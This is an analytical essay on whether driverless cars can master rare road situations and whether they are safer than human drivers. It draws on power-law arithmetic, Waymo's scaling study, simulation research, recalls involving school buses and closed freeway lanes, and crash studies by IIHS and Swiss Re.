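The companies that withdrew mostly came to expect full autonomy later than they had planned. How much later depends largely on the long tail of rare road situations. Developers hope that a fleet will eventually encounter most of these situations and learn enough to handle the rest. Skeptics reply that there are too many. Much of their objection is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on whether the software has common sense.

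### How slowly the surprises run out

The kinds of situations a car can meet on the road can be ranked from most to least common. A parked delivery van would be near the top and a loose ostrich far below it. Suppose each mile brings one situation, and the k-th most common kind makes up a fraction C × k^(−a) of them, where C is a constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. The larger a is, the faster the fractions shrink as k increases.

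After n miles, a fleet can expect to have met the kth most common kind of situation C × n × k^(−a) times. It has probably met every kind for which this number is above 1, meaning those with k below (C × n)^(1/a). Adding up the frequencies of the remaining kinds gives the chance that the next mile brings one the fleet has never seen. That chance shrinks in proportion to n^(−(a−1)/a).

With a = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3. After a million miles, about one mile in a hundred would still bring something new, and after a billion miles, about one in a thousand.

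| Value of a | Ten times the miles cuts the chance of a new kind by | Miles needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 times | 1,000,000 times as many |
| 1.5 | 2.2 times | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 4.6 times | 32 times as many |

The answer depends heavily on *a*, which nobody seems to have measured for driving. The answer also depends on how finely one sorts situations. Counting an ostrich and an emu as the same kind of obstacle will produce a different curve than counting them separately.

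Waymo's total driverless miles rose about tenfold between mid-2024 and August 2026, from roughly 20 million to more than 200 million. With a = 1.5, each of its cars should be about 2.2 times less likely to meet a new kind of situation on any given mile. But if the fleet also drives ten times as many miles a week, it meets 4.6 times as many new kinds of situation in that time. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars keep running into unexpected situations as the service spreads. A growing fleet would do so more often even if its software were steadily improving, so the number of strange incidents is a poor measure of the software's progress unless the number of miles driven is also known.

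### From three nines to six

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A car with three nines gets through 99.9% of miles without a failure, so it fails once in a thousand miles, while a car with six nines fails once in a million. The first car would fail far too often to work as a robotaxi, even though the two differ on only about one mile in a thousand.

Each extra nine means a tenfold cut in failures. If a car failed whenever it met a new kind of situation, and only then, each extra nine would take a thousand times as many miles at a = 1.5, and three more nines would take a billion times as many. A company that reached three nines after a million miles would need 10^15 miles to reach six. US drivers together would take about 300 years to drive that far.

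Developers cannot master rare situations by collecting miles alone, but they don't have to. Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, said in October 2025 that each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about the same amount of work, and that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. That is slow progress, but much better than needing a thousandfold increase in data for each nine. It suggests that engineers gain most of their reliability in ways other than collecting more miles.

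A successful demonstration is weak evidence of a car's reliability. A car with three nines, meaning it completes 99.9% of miles without a failure, has a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one. For a car with six nines, or 99.9999%, the chance is 99.998%. Even 1,000 miles without a failure wouldn't be enough to tell which car it was, since the less reliable one would complete them 37% of the time.

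### Rare events in the training data

Rarity also makes learning harder. Liu and Feng, in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Communications* published in 2024, argue that dangerous events are so rare in ordinary driving that most recorded data contain hardly any information about them. This problem differs a little from the long tail because it also affects common maneuvers. Cars often merge, but merges that nearly end in a crash are rare, and they differ in speed, distance, weather and what everyone else is doing. A network may need many examples to learn what they have in common.

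Even a large dataset can contain few examples of a rare situation. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained networks on 541 million examples of driving from Waymo, in batches of 512. If one example in a million showed a particular kind of near miss, only about one batch in 2,000 would contain one, and the batches in between would adjust the network to ordinary traffic. The whole dataset would hold about 540 such examples. These would come from only about 60 separate events, because the researchers cut roughly nine overlapping examples from each 30-second recording.

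The curse of rarity applies to testing too. If a software change halves or doubles the number of near misses of this kind, a test drive of a few thousand miles will almost certainly be too short to show the difference.

The obvious remedy is to sample rare situations more heavily than common ones. Tesla does this while collecting data, using triggers that save clips of unusual moments, and engineers can show a network the same rare clip many times during training. That helps with events the fleet has recorded, but repeating 60 events gives the network less variety than 6,000 different ones would.

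### Coping with something nobody has recorded

The arithmetic so far treats every new kind of situation as a failure. A more realistic version is

failures per mile = u × g × h + r

Here u is the chance of meeting a new kind of situation, g is the chance that the car mishandles it, h is the chance that the mistake does harm, and r is the rate of harmful mistakes in familiar situations. If a car meets a new kind of situation every 10,000 miles, mishandles one in ten of them, and does harm with one in a hundred of those mistakes, new situations cause harm once in 10 million miles. More driving reduces u very slowly. At a = 1.5, halving g reduces this harm as much as driving eight times as many miles.

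The best reason to think g can be low is that rare situations call for only a few kinds of response. A car that has never encountered an ostrich can still detect with lidar that something tall is in its lane, and slow down without identifying it. A network that has learned to keep its distance from objects in general handles most strange objects. Wayve's results in new countries also suggest that ordinary driving skill carries over well.

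General caution about obstacles works less well when the road ahead is physically clear but the car shouldn't use it. A coned-off freeway lane, for example, can be the emptiest lane in sight. In such cases the car has to recognize a rule as well as avoid obstacles.

### Waymo's scaling study

Language models improve predictably as developers increase training data, model size and computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether driving networks do the same. They trained 84 networks, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of human driving. Each network used five seconds of road users' movements in a scene to predict the next 11 seconds for eight of them.

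Prediction errors fell steadily as computing power C increased, roughly following a power law. The ideal model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the ideal number of examples to C^0.44, so a developer with ten times the computing power should use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget between model and data. They don't measure how fast a car becomes safer.

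For the same computing power, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. It therefore needed much more data for its size, which favors companies with large fleets. A small network is also easier to run on a car's computer.

Baniodeh and colleagues then tested driving, though only in simulation. They briefly retrained the networks to follow a route and ran them through 30-second scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as the networks grew. This is useful evidence because earlier studies had often found that better prediction didn't produce better driving.

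The study is weaker evidence about rare situations. Its test counts waiting too long at an intersection as a failure, just like hitting somebody, so the total number of failures could drop while the rare dangerous ones stayed as common. Other software also gave the networks a clean list of objects and road lines, so the test can't show whether more data helps a car recognize a road closure it would otherwise miss.

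The curves also bent, and a power law plus a constant fitted them better than a power law alone, so errors seemed to be approaching a floor. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do. The researchers mainly suspect the limited dataset, its overlapping examples and the simplified inputs. If they are right, better data would lower the floor. Their computing budgets spanned little more than a factor of a hundred, which was too narrow a range to settle the question.

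One smaller result supports the optimists' view. The team trained networks only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested how well the networks predicted the Waymo car's own driving. Ten observed miles improved the predictions as much as two or three miles of demonstration by a Waymo driver. A car in traffic observes many others, so a fleet collects more usable data than its own mileage provides.

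### Simulating what has rarely happened

Simulation is the most direct answer to the curse of rarity, because engineers can run a rare event as often as they like. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles a week, about a hundred times all the driverless miles it had reported by August 2026. If simulated miles were as informative as real ones, the thousandfold increase in the table would take a couple of months.

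Most simulated scenes are variations on situations that somebody has recorded or thought of, which limits how many new situations simulation can supply. World models, which generate video of driving scenes, have loosened this limit. In February 2026, Waymo presented one built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Because Genie 3 was trained on a wide range of video, Waymo's version can generate scenes that none of its cars has filmed, such as a tornado or an elephant, with matching lidar data. Wayve's GAIA-3, from December 2025, can replay a recorded scene with the car on a different path while everything else stays the same.

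A simulated elephant may look realistic but move incorrectly, and a car can't determine the depth of the water from a convincing picture of a flooded road. Engineers also have to decide how often each event happens. A test with a thousand simulated elephants shows how the car responds to them, but engineers can't use the result to calculate a failure rate per mile without knowing how often cars encounter elephants.

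Feng, Liu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated drivers around a test car to behave dangerously at the moments when it mattered most, then corrected the results for how unlikely that behavior was. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The correction depends on a good model of how people normally drive, and faster testing doesn't reveal dangers that the model leaves out.

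Networks can also learn in simulation without examples of human driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple had copies of one program share simulated roads for 1.6 billion kilometers and learn by trial and error. The trained program averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. That is impressive for rare interactions between cars, but the training doesn't cover a police officer's gesture or a school bus's stop arm unless somebody builds them into the simulator.

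### Stopping when unsure

Finally, a car can reduce h by slowing down or stopping when it can't determine how to respond. This is probably the main reason robotaxis can operate before anyone has mastered the long tail of rare situations. A car that stops in front of a strange object has in a sense mishandled it, but usually nobody gets hurt.

Stopping when uncertain only works if the software can detect its own uncertainty and the car can stop safely. A stopped car is a nuisance on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a freeway and can block fire engines outside a fire station. Developers also have to choose how much uncertainty should make the car stop. A car that stops at the slightest uncertainty will block traffic, while one that rarely stops will sometimes drive into danger. Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026 include examples of both problems.

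### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars began breaking this rule in September 2025 because of a software change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which uses Waymo's account, explains that the cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A version released on 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped correctly sometimes drove on because the software treated it as being in the bus's way.

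Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the problem persisted or came back. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted 19 violations, five of them after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about the updates. Some of those five violations may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix.

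Later evidence casts more doubt on the software fix. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began examining whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number isn't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, though a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

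At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators. The car's system sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a staff member in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

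This episode fits neither side's theory well. School buses are common, so it was not a long-tail failure, and Waymo had plenty of recordings of them. But long-tail calculations assume that a fleet keeps what it has learned, and this update made Waymo's cars worse at something they had been doing properly. Each new version can do the same. More data won't prevent this unless engineers also retest the old skills, and simulation is well suited to such testing.

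### The San Francisco power cut

During the power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars could mostly handle dark traffic lights but sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) traces these requests to a cautious rule that dated from the company's early days and had worked in smaller outages.

Requests back up quickly when they arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, then after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South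 of Market*, and Waymos delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operations more than of the driving software.

He has a good point, but the distinction doesn't show that simulated driving can solve the long tail. In a power cut, a rare situation becomes common for the whole fleet in the same hour. A simulator that tests one car at a time could have shown perfect behavior at every dark traffic signal without revealing this problem. The long-tail formula has the same weakness because it treats each mile as independent.

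Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they would hesitate less, and by revising its emergency plans. Only another power cut of that size would properly test the change. Its cars have also blocked San Francisco's traffic in situations where the outage information would not have helped. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge on 4 July 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November, and that the company paused its service in the city.

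### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures are the strongest recent evidence for the skeptics. The first three rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | A car passed a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and entered a construction zone | 1 |
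| 19 April | Cars did the same | 5 |
| 18 May | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Closed-lane incidents | 8 |
| 9 November | Closed-lane incidents | 3 |

Waymo restricted its freeway driving after the April incidents, lifted the restriction after improving how its cars handled planned closures, then stopped freeway driving on 19 May. It said the problems occurred because its software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding another hazard. The June update improved recognition, changed how the software prioritized hazards and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Hubbard dates the return to the end of July. The earlier date may refer to a limited restart.

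The same kind of failure then recurred. Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame in November. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. California barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that these incidents had followed the earlier "corrective actions" (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

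There were at least 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. This suggests the June update achieved little, though the fleet had grown by about 16% between the two recalls and Waymo doesn't publish its freeway miles, so the rate per mile may have fallen. Fifteen of the 24 incidents happened on just three days. Every car runs the same software, so one confusing closure can cause several incidents.

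The recordings in Waymo's scaling study included construction zones, road closures and freeways, so closures aren't a new kind of situation either. Either the company had too few examples of closed freeway lanes, which would favor collecting more data, or the network didn't learn what it needed from them, which is closer to what Marcus and Mitchell would expect.

On the day of the freeway recall, Waymo also recalled the same vehicles because they did not always stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to. The car in Waymo's 2019 video could obey an officer's hand signals, but seven years later the fleet still couldn't do so reliably enough.

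### What would settle it

Developers could measure the long tail directly by logging each new kind of situation their cars meet, using fixed definitions. The number of kinds seen would grow in proportion to n^(1/a), so doubling the miles would raise it by 59% if a is 1.5 and by 41% if a is 2. This measurement would replace the guess in the table. Waymo says that local peculiarities are becoming fewer with each city, so it may already have such a log.

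Failure rates in newly opened cities would be better still, because they also show how well the software handles the situations it encounters. Researchers would need a fixed list of failures, such as entering a closed road, passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance, and would count them per mile from the first day of driverless operation. If each new city starts with a lower rate than the last, at a similar level of difficulty, the software is generalizing. It is mostly learning particular places if every city starts with an equally high rate that falls only with local miles.

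Waymo's cars in California average about 170 miles a day, so 100 cars in a new city would drive 4 million miles in about eight months. At ten listed failures per million miles, they would have about 40 failures, enough to distinguish the city's failure rate from one half as high. Measuring rates of death or serious injury would take far longer.

The public data aren't good enough to settle this. California's figures don't separate new cities from old ones. By Hubbard's count, they show that remote staff helped the cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. A flat rate over one quarter is weak evidence, because with a = 1.5 a 30% rise in total miles would reduce the chance of encountering a new situation by only 8%.

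Waymo's next return to the freeways may provide an answer sooner, but only if the company publishes the number of miles driven. The autumn list begins on 1 October, about two months after the date Hubbard gives for the restart, when access was still returning gradually. A period of that length without problems would look like success, but it could mean that the cars had not yet met enough closures.

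## Whether driverless cars are safer than people, and how that can be shown

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and researchers outside the company have reached broadly the same result. It is much harder to show that the cars also cause fewer deaths, because Americans drive about 90 million miles for every traffic death.

### Why deaths take so many miles

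Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the research organization RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. Suppose a fleet has a chance F of a death in each mile. Its chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which shrinks as n grows. Once that chance falls to 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is below F. For rare events, this takes about

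n = −ln(1 − C) / F

miles, where C is the confidence required. With C at 95% and F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013, the answer is 275 million miles. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a fleet can prove itself on them much sooner.

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to match people | Miles needed to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
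| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last column allow for some failures and give the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. The human death rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

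In 2016, when Google had 55 test cars and had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. Waymo has since driven most of the required 275 million miles while carrying passengers. Its published safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, and it was adding about 50 million a quarter, so it must have passed 275 million in July. But that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

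### What the crash studies found

Waymo's researchers published a comparison over 56.7 million driverless miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than people would have had over the same distance. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

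Waymo uses the same method in its online updates, the latest of which covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
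| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the result a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%, and even the low end would be a large improvement.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied the liability claims that other people make against a driver's insurance. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles in four cities.

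The most useful study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, because it did not rely on Waymo's judgment about which crashes to count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes with a person driving, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

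Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. People driving in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The researchers excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor for people to report. This judgment is the weak point, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because Waymo would match the human rate only if people would have reported about 139 of those 308.

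Results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though only two Waymo crashes there met the study's criteria. The study also found no improvement for cyclists, but it included only three cyclist crashes, too few to be likely to reveal an improvement.

California recorded 201 Waymo collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, according to Hubbard. That is higher than the IIHS figure for people, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the state counts any contact, however minor. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. IIHS found that people would report 17% of Waymo's driverless crashes. If the same share applies to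 the California collisions, the comparable rate would be about 1.0 per million miles.

The California series is better for tracking Waymo over time. The second quarter had 291 collisions over fewer miles, so the rate fell by about 40%. Extra driving without passengers explains part of the drop, but collisions per ride also fell by 29%.

### Building a fair human benchmark

Comparing crashes per mile is not enough to show whether driverless cars are safer than people, because robotaxi companies and human drivers don't report the same kinds of crashes. Companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA until the rules changed in June 2025. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

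Waymo starts with police records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo also weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi fleet's record includes only its own cars' miles, so the right comparison is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing robotaxis with the lower number makes them look much worse than they are.

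IIHS built its benchmark separately, without the district weighting or the correction for unreported injuries. With that correction removed from Waymo's figures, the two benchmarks can be roughly compared in human injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | IIHS | Waymo, correction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

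The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. That weighting is reasonable, but it strongly affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. Using the IIHS figure for San Francisco, with the correction for unreported crashes added back, would reduce Waymo's overall advantage in injury crashes from 82% to 71%.

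### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's involvement in most of this research is less of a problem than it sounds, because the crash reports are public, the company publishes a list of the ones it used, and IIHS reached a similar result with its own method. Every study still depends on Waymo's mileage figures, but Waymo would have to have overstated them more than fivefold to cancel out the difference in injury crashes.

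The objection that Waymo drives on easier roads is harder to answer. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody had the mileage data to adjust for this. Waymo's weighting compares districts, not individual streets, so slower roads may explain some of the reduction in serious injuries. Other differences may work against Waymo. For instance, 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that it does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

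Waymo's use of newer cars explains very little of the difference. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent models, which have better safety equipment, and found reductions of 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Each was only two percentage points smaller than in the comparison with human drivers overall.

Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares applied to serious injuries, and such drivers avoided every one of those crashes, Waymo's advantage would fall from 95% to about 89%. This estimate is rough, because the categories overlap and nobody knows how many miles impaired drivers cover.

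Waymo's figures include crashes that other people caused, so they are a conservative measure of its own driving. IIHS judged Waymo to be the likely or possible main cause in 10 of the 64 crashes. If hesitant robotaxis provoked other drivers into crashing, they should be rear-ended more often than human-driven cars. In the IIHS data they were rear-ended 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes the true rates could be about the same. Waymo's count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a tree.

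Empty cars also affect the comparison. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes with airbag deployments were also 82% less frequent. But empty miles add traffic. If the California share applied everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider aboard, still 66% below the human rate per vehicle mile.

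Finally, the software changes as the miles accumulate. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that past miles are certain to be relevant only if everything stays the same. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that an update can make a car worse. The injury figures suggest that this hasn't happened with crashes overall. The reduction was 82% at 170 million miles and still 82% after another 100 million, so the newer software must have performed about as well as the older versions.

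The improvement in serious injuries is less certain. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026) and 95% at 271 million. All three percentages are consistent with a total of about three crashes, which would mean Waymo had none in the last 100 million miles. However, Waymo classifies a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the total may omit some recent crashes. If ten more turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 78%.

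### Deaths and serious injuries

At least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. The first died in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars. The Waymo was empty and waiting at a traffic light when another vehicle hit it from behind. The crash killed one person and injured seven, according to NBC Bay Area. Shaban, a reporter there, found from federal records that it was the first fatal US collision involving a car with no one in the driver's seat.

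*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the second death, in August 2026. A man stepped into the road, and an empty Waymo going 24 mph on the far side detected him from about 150 feet away and began to slow. An SUV going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone then hit him and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph by the time he struck its left rear side. The Waymo stopped at once, unlike the Cruise car that dragged its victim in 2023. Police said nobody was at fault.

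Waymo's reports to NHTSA describe several serious injuries since the June cutoff. According to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian in July and then crossed into the path of a Waymo. The Machine Record also reports that an SUV on the wrong side of the road hit another Waymo there in September, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped for it, and two of the speeding car's passengers reported serious injuries.

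If police records confirm that all three crashes were serious, Waymo's total will rise from three to six. Human drivers would have had about 70 such crashes over the miles Waymo had probably driven by the end of October, so Waymo would still have had over 90% fewer.

Waymo's cars have also hit people directly. One struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child reported minor injuries, and the NTSB is investigating.

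### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record is much harder to judge. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in Austin by January 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles, nearly all with a safety monitor in the car. That is one crash every 57,000 miles. Fortune compared this with the rate for human drivers, which is one every 229,000 miles in Tesla's statistics and about one every 500,000 in federal figures. The federal figure seems to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, and counting vehicles would make it about one every 300,000 miles.

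A bigger problem is that Tesla's 14 crashes may include minor ones that human drivers would never report. Counting all 14 gives a rate of 17.5 per million miles, more than four times the 4.06 that IIHS found for human drivers. If people would report only 17% of them, as with Waymo's crashes, the rate would be about 3, slightly lower than the human rate. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because Tesla's service opened just after NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts. The early robotaxis could therefore have been safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

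The crash descriptions would have helped, but Tesla was the only operator that blacked out all of its descriptions, and it did not release the 17 until May 2026. Electrek found that the automated system was not at fault in most of them but that some were "genuinely concerning". NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because it had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Those late reports may concern customers' cars as well as robotaxis.

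The evidence on cars without monitors is newer and more mixed. Tesla told investors in July that these cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), but "notable" has no standard definition. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that NHTSA's data for the month to mid-July list two crashes, both caused by people hitting a stopped or parked Tesla.

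The Cybercab then had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Electrek (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that robotaxi crashes have recently risen faster than miles driven. Like Fortune's, these counts don't separate minor contacts from crashes that a person would report.

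By late October, Tesla's cars had driven 3.3 million miles unsupervised. At the IIHS rates, human drivers would have had about 13 police-reported crashes over that distance, five of them with injuries. That would be enough for a first comparison of ordinary crashes if Tesla published mileage by city and full crash details. It is far too little driving to compare serious-injury crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had only 0.7 of them, so even if Tesla had none, that would be very weak evidence that its cars are safer. To show that they are, Tesla would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

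Tesla's statistics for customers using supervised FSD can't show how safe the system is without a driver, because they measure a person and a computer together. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) also pointed to "serious statistical problems" in the statistics.

### What would settle the question of deaths

The IIHS data provide a better human benchmark for robotaxis than the national death rate. Human drivers in the same urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. The same statistical method can be used to calculate how far a fleet must drive to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human one.

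| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |
| 5 | 477 million |

If the San Francisco and Dallas crashes are the only two, Waymo had probably driven far enough by the end of September. But there may be others, and the human rate isn't weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately, and publishes no separate figure for them.

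The number of miles needed to show a difference depends on how large the difference is. If Waymo's true rate is half the human rate, it would need about 560 million miles for an 80% chance of showing this. At its recent pace, it should reach that total around the end of 2027. If its rate is only 20% lower, it would need more than 5 billion miles.

Those totals would show whether Waymos are involved in fewer fatal crashes, but not whether they *cause* fewer, since other vehicles started both of the crashes described above. Comparing how many they cause would require investigators to judge fault in the same way for robotaxis and people. Waymo has tried to find out sooner by simulating real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they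 come from simulated crashes in a single city.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to say whether anybody was supervising. They also want the regulator to use the same injury scale as police reports and to stop companies from blacking out whole descriptions. With those changes, researchers could assess Tesla and Zoox as well as Waymo, without reading every crash report by hand.

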